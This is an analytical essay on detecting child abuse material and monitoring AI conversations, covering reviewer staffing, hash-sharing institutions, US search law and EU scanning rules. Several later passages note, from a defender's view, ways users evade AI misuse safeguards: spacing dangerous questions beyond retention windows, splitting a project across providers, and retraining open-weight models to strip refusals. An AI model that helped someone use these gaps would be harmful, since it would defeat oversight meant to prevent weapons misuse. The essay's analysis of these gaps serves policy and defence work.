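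The evidence for counseling is weaker than its popularity suggests. Moderators who rated their workplace's support for wellbeing as poor were more likely to be depressed, but depression may also make people judge their employer more harshly. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* tracked participants in a resilience program for 18 months, an unusually long period. But to show that a program works, researchers need a similar group without it, because the average can improve simply because the most distressed people leave. Companies shouldn't wait for that evidence before offering counseling, but they also shouldn't treat counseling as a substitute for showing people fewer disturbing images.

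A better queue can reduce the number of images reviewers have to open, and no psychological study is needed to know that this spares them some distress. If software groups copies of an image, one decision can cover all of them. In 2023 NCMEC received a million reports in one day because of a single viral meme, and it could cope only because software clustered them. NCMEC staff are also labeling every viewable file it has received since 1998. Several people have to look at each file now so that their colleagues won't have to look at it again.

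### What automation leaves for people

How much automation spares each reviewer depends on what the company does with the time it saves. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 abusive images a day, 900 of them already on a hash list. If the company stops reviewing known images, the team sees only 100. But if the company then cuts the team by 90%, each remaining reviewer sees as many abusive images as before, and all of them are new, so that reviewer's day may be worse even though the total harm has fallen.

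Some platforms have people view only the material their software ranks as most severe. Grossman and colleagues point out that staff then see fewer images, but the images are more harmful. Errors also matter most in these cases, so reviewers have to make the most careful decisions with no easier work in between. Mixing in routine cases would give them some relief but would require more staff.

Many people hope language models will take over the first review. The 43 specialists in workshops run by Kelley and colleagues expected generative AI to improve moderators' wellbeing, among other benefits. A model could describe an image in words, or mark the relevant lines in a long conversation, so a person sees less of the original.

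The idea that language models can protect human reviewers by checking flagged material first is still mostly a hope. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) examined 49 sources on language models in this kind of work, up to May 2026. Of the 14 about moderation, four had evidence on speed, cost or efficiency, and only one had original evidence from human reviewers. None of the 18 about fraud gave a clear cost or time per decision. Companies may know more than they publish, since details could help people evade their systems. But outsiders can't yet tell whether a model's first review protects human reviewers or just leaves them with harder cases.

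### How many reviewers a service needs

The number of people a company must employ is approximately:

staff = (flags per day × minutes per flag ÷ review minutes per shift) × (365 ÷ days each person works per year)

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 image flags a day and each takes one minute to review. If reviewers spend five hours of each shift reviewing, the platform needs about 33 of them on duty every day. If each works 220 days a year, it has to employ about 55. Limiting exposure to three hours a day would raise the number employed to about 92, which helps explain why companies resist such limits.

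Even a small shortage of reviewers soon creates a large backlog. If the team can review only 9,500 of the 10,000 daily flags, 15,000 will be waiting after 30 days. If one flag in 400 is urgent, about the share of reports that NCMEC escalated in 2025, the backlog will contain around 38 urgent cases. The company therefore needs to take a quick first look at every flag, even if the full review has to wait.

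Flagged AI conversations take much longer to review. Someone reading 250 words a minute needs 80 minutes for a 20,000-word transcript. Even if reviews averaged 15 minutes, 10,000 biology flags a day would require 500 people on duty and about 830 on staff. A company could hardly hire that many virologists, though it could hire that many moderators.

It could instead have generalists spend three minutes on each flag, clear the obvious homework and medical questions, and pass the rest to specialists. If they pass on 5%, specialists receive 500 flags a day. At 30 minutes each, that takes 50 specialists on duty and about 83 on staff. A language model could replace many of the generalists. Either way, specialists never see a dangerous request that the first reviewer mistook for homework, so some of them should regularly check a random sample of the cleared flags.

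### When most flags are false

Staffing calculations assume that reviewers stay alert. In the earlier example, only 0.9% of the single classifier's flags are correct, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 99.1% of the time. Laboratory evidence supports Axelsson's concern about how people respond when most flags are false. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

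When reviewers miss harmful items, the recall of the whole system falls. If a classifier catches 90% of harmful items and a reviewer recognizes 93% of those, the system finds 84%. If the reviewer recognizes only 70%, the system finds 63% with the same classifier.

The opposite mistake occurs when the software is nearly always right. People then tend to accept its decision without checking, which psychologists call automation bias. With hash matches like Google's, a reviewer has little reason to expect the next image to be someone's harmless photo. Showing a high confidence score beside the image could make this worse. A company could hide the score until the reviewer has made a first judgment, and have a second person decide cases where the judgment and the score differ.

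A company can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by adding cases with known answers to the queue. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. In child protection, every positive test case means showing someone another abuse image. AI companies can use invented conversations about biology or hacking, which are much less distressing, so they have little excuse for not measuring how often their reviewers miss something.

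### Reviewing AI conversations

Reviewers of most biology and cybersecurity flags have less need to tolerate disturbing images than reviewers of CSAM do, but they must be able to tell whether a laboratory step is routine and whether code attacks a system its author doesn't own. People who can do this are expensive to hire, and few want to spend their days reading students' questions. They may also learn something dangerous from an answer the model should have withheld, so the company has to vet them as well as its users.

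AI companies still can't ignore psychological harm, because their staff read threats, sexual role-play and requests for abuse material. Gauthier and colleagues warn that people who attack AI models to test them face similar risks. A virologist who signed up to review conversations about laboratory methods shouldn't have to open one about child abuse just because both arrived in the same queue.

Privacy is harder to protect in a transcript than in a single image. A long conversation may reveal a user's illness, employer and family problems along with the flagged question. The company could show the reviewer only the passages around the flag and require a reason for opening the rest. But the omitted context may clear the user, as Cassio's messages with the pediatrician did, so the reviewer should have to request more of it before recommending a ban or a police report.

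If a business customer's privacy agreement keeps the AI company's staff from reading flagged conversations, the customer's own safety officer could review the flag and return a decision without sharing the text. A hospital's officer would often know better than an outsider whether a request fits a doctor's work, but might hesitate to report a colleague. The AI company would still need to keep its automatic blocks, since it couldn't check the officer's answer.

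## The laws and shared institutions behind detection

Software for finding child abuse images would have achieved far less without laws and shared institutions. Nearly every country bans the material, a few trusted organizations confirm which images qualify, companies share digital fingerprints of those images, and US law gives companies one place to report them. AI companies have only parts of this system for biology and cybersecurity. For example, if a hospital's safety officer and an AI company disagreed about whether a doctor's conversation was dangerous, no outside body could settle the question, a problem that reviewers of child abuse images rarely face.

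### How one confirmed image reaches many companies

More than 170 countries have joined a UN protocol, adopted in 2000, that obliges them to outlaw producing and distributing CSAM. National definitions still differ in borderline cases, which may help explain why German police found only about half of NCMEC's reports criminally relevant. But a company can block most confirmed images regardless of which country the user is in.

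Companies also add to the lists they use. According to the Tech Coalition, Sony's gaming division compares images with the hash lists of NCMEC and the IWF, the two lists that member companies use most. It sends what it finds to NCMEC, which converts the images to hashes and distributes the hashes to other companies. Because Sony's software connects directly to NCMEC's, processing a report takes less than five minutes. The division filed only 4,102 reports in 2022, but it had the same lists and the same route to the police as companies that file millions.

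A shared list can also spread a mistake. If the organization behind it wrongly confirms a harmless picture as abuse material, every company that trusts the list will flag it. Outsiders can't easily check the entries, because possessing the images is a crime. Google has its own staff check each hash before using it, but a small company may have nobody who can. The system therefore depends heavily on how carefully a few organizations work.

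### A duty to report without a duty to search

US law requires providers to report CSAM as soon as reasonably possible after gaining "actual knowledge" of it (Counsel Stack, *Reporting requirements of providers*). A provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and willfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000, or $1 million for a repeat offense, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the statute. The GovInfo (2022) version had maximum fines of $150,000 and $300,000. Both versions state that providers need not monitor their users.

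This rule lets a company avoid most of the duty by not looking. The rule exists partly for constitutional reasons. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government and its agents, but not by a company that searches its own servers for its own reasons. If Congress ordered companies to search, defendants could argue that the companies had become government agents and needed warrants. A court that agreed might exclude the evidence.

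A law that made AI companies search every conversation for signs of weapons work would face the same objection. Congress could more safely require them to report dangerous cases they already know about, though it would first have to define which cases count as dangerous.

### Why it matters who opened the file

American police may repeat a private party's search without a warrant, as long as they learn nothing significant that is new. *United States of America versus Richard Edward Brillhart* (Newsom, 2026), a federal appeals ruling, reviews the two main precedents for this "private-search doctrine". In a 1984 case, employees of a freight company opened a damaged package, found white powder and called a federal agent, who also looked inside. The Supreme Court held that the agent needed no warrant, because it was virtually certain that he would find nothing else of significance. In a 1980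 case, a private party had read the labels on some boxes of film but had not watched the films. Government agents then watched them without a warrant, and the Court held that this went beyond the private search.

If a Google employee has viewed a user's file, the police can view it too without a warrant. Courts disagree about files that only software has matched. Federal appeals courts covering Texas, Ohio and Florida treat the match as a private search, which lets the police open the file without a warrant, but those covering New York, North Carolina and California do not.

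Newsom's July 2026 ruling is the newest on the permissive side. Google had found four illegal files in Richard Brillhart's email accounts. Its staff had viewed three of them, and software had matched the fourth by its hash to a file an employee had confirmed earlier. A Florida officer opened all four without a warrant. Brillhart argued that the hash match was like the label on a film box. Newsom disagreed, because software calculates a hash from the same ones and zeros that make up the picture. He also thought a computer comparing hashes was less likely to make a mistake than a person comparing two pictures.

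The Second Circuit, which covers New York, had ruled the other way in 2024. It held that Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so the defendant kept his privacy in his own unopened copy of an image even though a Google employee had looked at someone else's copy. The court added that the match might well have justified a warrant, so its ruling would slow the police down without making the match useless.

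Newsom's argument is strongest for exact hashes. Brillhart's case seems to have involved MD5, a cryptographic hash for which accidental matches are extraordinarily rare. But to show that hashing is accurate, Newsom also cites another court's acceptance of a "one in fifty billion" error rate. That figure is commonly claimed for PhotoDNA, which uses perceptual hashes, and a perceptual match shows only that two pictures are similar. Judges should ask which kind of hash a company used before they rely on its accuracy.

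Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026) describes a case in which this distinction could matter. Nobody at Snapchat or NCMEC had watched the video, but NCMEC had matched it to "visually similar files" that its staff had already categorized. Wisconsin's supreme court still ruled that the police could view it without a warrant. In April 2026, the defendant asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, according to the Court's docket for *Michael Joseph Gasper, Petitioner v. Wisconsin* (2026).

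An improper search doesn't always ruin a prosecution. In March 2026 Judge Thacker, writing for the appeals court that covers North Carolina, held that files in a private Google Drive keep their constitutional protection. The court still let prosecutors use evidence from the defendant's home, because time had passed and he had consented to a search of his phone. Google discloses in each report whether an employee opened the file, according to the ruling as published by FindLaw, so officers can tell when to ask for a warrant.

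A report based only on an AI classifier's score would be weaker than any of these. In the hash cases, a person had already confirmed the same image or a similar one, but nobody would have read the flagged conversation. Newsom expressly left open whether a search with no human involvement could qualify. If an employee first read the relevant messages and recorded which ones, the police could probably read those messages without a warrant but might need one for the rest of the account.

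### Europe's temporary permission

American companies may search their users' messages unless a law forbids it, but in the EU messages are confidential, so a company needs a legal exception to scan them. Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026), a Norwegian guide to EU law, explains that this confidentiality rule has applied to webmail and messaging services since December 2020. A temporary regulation then allowed voluntary scanning for CSAM and grooming until it lapsed on April 3, 2026, after the European Parliament rejected an extension.

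The replacement passed that July even though members of the European Parliament voted 314 to 276 to reject the governments' text, according to European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). The rejection failed because, at that stage, it required a majority of all the Parliament's members, including those who were absent. The Parliament added an exemption for end-to-end encrypted messages, and the governments accepted it. WhatsApp and Signal are exempt, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). The new regulation runs until April 3, 2028.

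The regulation, which the European Commission had proposed as a simple extension of the old one, sets conditions for companies that scan:

- A person must confirm new material or grooming before the company reports it. Matches with known material don't need this check.
- Software that scans text may detect suspicious patterns but must not be able to "deduce the substance" of a message.
- Users must have a way to complain to the company and must be able to go to court.
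- Companies must delete data about suspected abuse within 12 months.
- Each year, companies must publish how often their tools raise false alarms.

The requirement for human confirmation fits the evidence on classifiers' accuracy, but the condition on text may be a problem for newer tools. Microsoft's text patterns could plausibly satisfy that condition. Language models that analyze a conversation over several weeks are the better technology, but they detect grooming by interpreting what the messages mean, and a company might have to show that its model doesn't do that.

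The annual figures will be useful only if companies calculate them the same way. The regulation requires "numbers and ratios" of false positives, but a ratio could be a share of flags or of all messages. The Commission has to design a standard form for these reports, so it can prevent this confusion by asking for the total number of flags and the total number of messages.

These rules cover communication between people, so they probably don't apply to a conversation between one person and a chatbot, though general data protection law still applies.

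### The dispute over permanent rules

The temporary regulation is meant to last only until the EU agrees on a permanent one, which the Commission proposed in May 2022 and critics call "Chat Control". *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) explains that the original plan included scanning encrypted messages. The Parliament and the national governments are now mainly arguing about whose unencrypted messages companies may search, and for what.

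According to a leaked German diplomatic cable from November 2026, at least nine governments want to let companies search voluntarily for known images, new images and grooming. Several others would leave out grooming, and some would allow searches only for known images. The Parliament wants searches to be limited to known material and specific users, and approved in advance. In *Chat Control 2*, Alexandersson (2026) reports that Ireland, which leads the talks for the governments, has no mandate to accept this model for private messages.

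Encryption is also in dispute again. In June, negotiators provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. But *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a document leaked on December 1 in which Ireland proposes that the rules on voluntary scanning no longer explicitly protect them. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning, in which software checks a message on the user's device before encrypting it. The temporary regulation rules this out by exempting messages to which encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The next negotiating session is due on December 8. If it fails, the temporary rules stay in force.

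Supporters of scanning point to what it finds. *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*, from the EPP Group, the largest in the Parliament, states that up to 99% of reports of abuse material have come from companies' voluntary searches. It also claims that the lapse in the rules caused the EU to miss as many as 55,000 reports a day. That figure is hard to believe, because NCMEC's worldwide total for 2024, slightly higher than the Commission's, was 20.5 million reports, or about 56,000 a day. Chat, messaging and email services made 344,000 reports about the EU that year, or about 940 a day. The group seems to have used a worldwide total for the EU, though the loss could still have been serious.

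The better argument for general scanning is that it can find people nobody suspects. If the police need a suspect before a company may search, an offender who has attracted no attention can keep sharing known images in private messages. A user's complaint or a public post may reveal some of these people, but probably not most. France and Hungary also insist on including grooming, where a report may come in time to protect a child.

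Opponents object to searching everyone to find a few. Stefan von Raumer, the bar association's president, argues that mass surveillance without suspicion doesn't become lawful just because companies carry it out voluntarily. Even the temporary regulation states that scanning interferes with the privacy of all users, including victims who write to a lawyer or a trusted adult. Euronews (2025) quotes the campaigner Patrick Breyer calling the governments' position a "Trojan Horse" for error-prone surveillance.

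The evidence on accuracy favors the governments that would allow scanning only for known images. Hash matching with human review makes few mistakes, while nobody has shown that grooming classifiers work well on ordinary European messages. But von Raumer's objection applies even to a perfectly accurate tool, because it would still search innocent people's messages.

### Expansion to other content

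Critics also fear that companies or governments will use the same software to look for other material. This is technically easy, because hash matching compares numbers and works with any list of hashes. It has already happened to some extent. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared hash database for terrorist images and videos. Another example, mentioned in the Tech Coalition's account of TikTok, is StopNCII.org, which helps adults stop the spread of their intimate images.

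Many people would welcome both of these uses, so they are poor evidence that scanning leads to political censorship. They do show that nothing in the technology limits its use. The limits come from the law and the organizations that run the lists. To add pictures of a protest, a government would need the cooperation of one of these organizations or a company, and the public might not find out because the lists are secret.

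AI monitoring can expand even more easily. Somebody has to collect and confirm images before a hash list can cover a new subject, but a company may only need to rewrite its policy to change what a language model looks for. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5, for example, also covered attempts to copy the model, which mainly threaten Anthropic's business. Anthropic announced this, but a government could ask for additions that the company was not free to disclose.

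### Sharing signals about people

Three things make it possible for a company to share a confirmed image as a fingerprint, or hash. The same file turns up again elsewhere, so another company can match it. The hash reveals little about the picture, although researchers have recovered rough shapes from PhotoDNA hashes. The image is also illegal whoever has it, so the second company doesn't need to know the first user's circumstances.

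Suspicious conversations are harder for companies to share than known abuse images. Two groomers rarely send the same messages in the same order, so a hash of one conversation would match almost nothing. Sharing the text itself would expose the child's private life to more strangers. The text's meaning may also depend on the participants' ages and on what happened before, which a company receiving the text can't see.

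Companies can instead share information about the people involved. The Tech Coalition launched a program called Lantern for this purpose in November 2023, and OpenAI has since joined. Members share signals from accounts that broke their child safety rules. A signal might be an email address, a username or a keyword that offenders use, and it isn't proof of abuse. The company that receives it is supposed to investigate the account on its own service and make its own decision. In a pilot, the file-hosting service Mega shared web addresses, which Meta used to find and remove more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, Facebook pages and Instagram accounts.

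Lantern is most useful when an offender moves a child from a game to a messaging app, because the messaging company can search for the username that the game company shared.

Sharing signals can spread a mistake from one service to the next. Suppose a company shares 10,000 account identifiers, of which 1% belong to innocent people. If each of those 100 people has accounts with three other members, and those members ban them without investigating, the result is 300 wrongful bans. Mark, the father whom Google reported over photos for a doctor, could have lost accounts at companies that never saw the photos. Those companies might also file their own reports, and the police could mistake these repeats of one error for independent evidence. Each shared signal should therefore include its source, and the company that sent it should be able to withdraw it everywhere.

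### What AI companies tell one another

The nearest equivalent for AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of their models. A company that discovers a new type of jailbreak can warn the others before attackers try it on them, which is more like sharing a software flaw than a suspect's username.

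Companies can share signs of misuse more easily for cyberattacks than for biology. Malicious software is a file, so companies can share its hash, and an attack often uses particular servers or web addresses that others can block. Security companies have exchanged such details for decades. A biology conversation usually leaves no hash or address to share. The part most useful to other companies may be a description of a dangerous method, which becomes more dangerous as more people read it.

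Neither kind of warning solves the problem of a project split between companies. If someone asks four rival services five questions each, the companies would have to compare users to notice. Lantern's members can justify this because the accounts they share information about have broken rules against child exploitation. A person who asked five ordinary questions about viruses may have broken no rule, and a shared list of such people would consist mostly of students and scientists. Companies that agreed on which customers to refuse might also face questions under competition law.

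A narrower exchange would be easier to defend. Companies could share identifiers only after trained reviewers had confirmed a serious attempt at misuse, and only for a limited time. This would miss patient attackers whose requests all look innocent, but it would make it harder for banned users to move to another service.

### Testing for material that nobody may create

Laws against CSAM also restrict people who want to prevent it. As OpenAI has pointed out, US law forbids developers from prompting an image model for CSAM to test whether it can produce any. Developers therefore use indirect evidence, such as whether the model refuses a request in words, whether its training data contained known CSAM, and whether it can produce both adult sexual content and pictures of children. None of this evidence shows what a determined user could get the model to produce.

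In November 2025 the British government proposed an exception in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. It would allow the government to authorize AI developers and child protection organizations such as the IWF to test whether models can generate abuse material, extreme pornography, or intimate images made without consent.

This approach is sensible because it limits the exception to vetted testers. But those testers would have to store or destroy what they produced, and they would suffer some of the same harm as moderators. An authorization from Britain also wouldn't protect a tester in California, so a company with offices in both countries would have to keep the work, and any images, in Britain.

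Biology testers face fewer legal obstacles because asking an AI model about a virus is generally legal. Their harder problem is agreeing on which answers should count as failures.

### No agreed definition and no common hub

Statutes define CSAM, but no law defines which AI answers about biology or computer security are dangerous, so each AI company writes its own policy. OpenAI and SecureBio gave the same model quite different scores on biology requests, possibly because they disagreed about what it should refuse. If two companies each reported 1,000 dangerous conversations, readers could not tell whether both had used the same definition of dangerous.

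Some help becomes less dangerous over time, such as help with exploiting a software flaw that everyone has since fixed. Any shared list of dangerous topics would therefore need regular revision, and someone would need the authority to remove entries as well as add them.

AI companies also have no common place to send their reports. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, and the EU's AI Act places a similar duty on providers of the most capable models. But these rules mainly concern failures of a model or of a company's security. They don't create a place to report a conversation in which a user seems to be planning an attack, so a company has to decide whether to report it and, if so, whether to contact the local police or a national agency.

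A hub for such reports would need legal permission to hold dangerous information and staff who understand biology and computer security. It would also need a way to send cases abroad. NCMEC can forward a report to police in another country because both countries ban the material. But if an AI user's request is legal where they live, the police there may have no power to investigate.

### Conversations that nobody keeps

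Some business customers pay for AI services on the condition that the provider doesn't store their data. Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reasons to ask for this. The provider can still run automatic checks while the model answers and block a harmful response, but it can't read the conversation later.

This matters most when somebody spreads a project over time. Suppose a user asks one relevant question a week for 20 weeks. A company that keeps traffic for 30 days, as Anthropic does for its most capable models, never has more than five of these questions on record at once. A company that keeps no traffic sees only one at a time. It could store just a count of flags for each account, which would reveal less about the user than stored traffic, but then it couldn't check whether the flags had been correct.

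Providers can make narrow exceptions to no-retention agreements. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company scans uploaded images for CSAM and may keep a flagged image for human review even if the customer has such an agreement. Customers can accept this because the category is clear and hardly any legitimate business needs such images. An exception for "dangerous biology" would be much harder to agree on with a pharmaceutical company.

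Encryption has so far been less of an obstacle for AI companies than for messaging services, because a model normally has to process readable text. That may be changing with systems like the one Meta announced in 2025 for WhatsApp's AI features, which processes messages inside protected hardware so that Meta can't read them. A provider could build automatic checks into such a system, but its staff couldn't review a flagged conversation unless the user chose to share it.

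### Models that run on the user's own computer

All of this depends on a company running the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately. The developer receives no prompts from these users, can't ban them and can't recall a copy after finding a fault. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. An attacker blocked by a commercial service can switch to an open-weight model, although it may be less capable.

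Monitoring on the user's own machine would be the only direct substitute. Apple's withdrawn plan for scanning photos showed how strongly people object to that. Apple at least controlled the software on its phones, but someone who runs an open-weight model controls all the software and could delete the monitor.

If someone makes an abuse image at home and uploads it, a platform's classifier may still catch it, and reviewers can then add its hash to a list. Lawmakers can also target the tools used to make these images. The British bill would make it a crime to possess or distribute AI models designed to make CSAM, punishable by up to five years in prison. A general model with extensive knowledge of biology would be much harder to outlaw.

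Text about a weapon may never pass through another company's filter, because the user can read it on the screen and act on it. Any later check has to be on what the person does next, such as ordering DNA from a company that screens its customers and the sequences they request. A cyberattack may face no such check until it reaches the target's own defenses.
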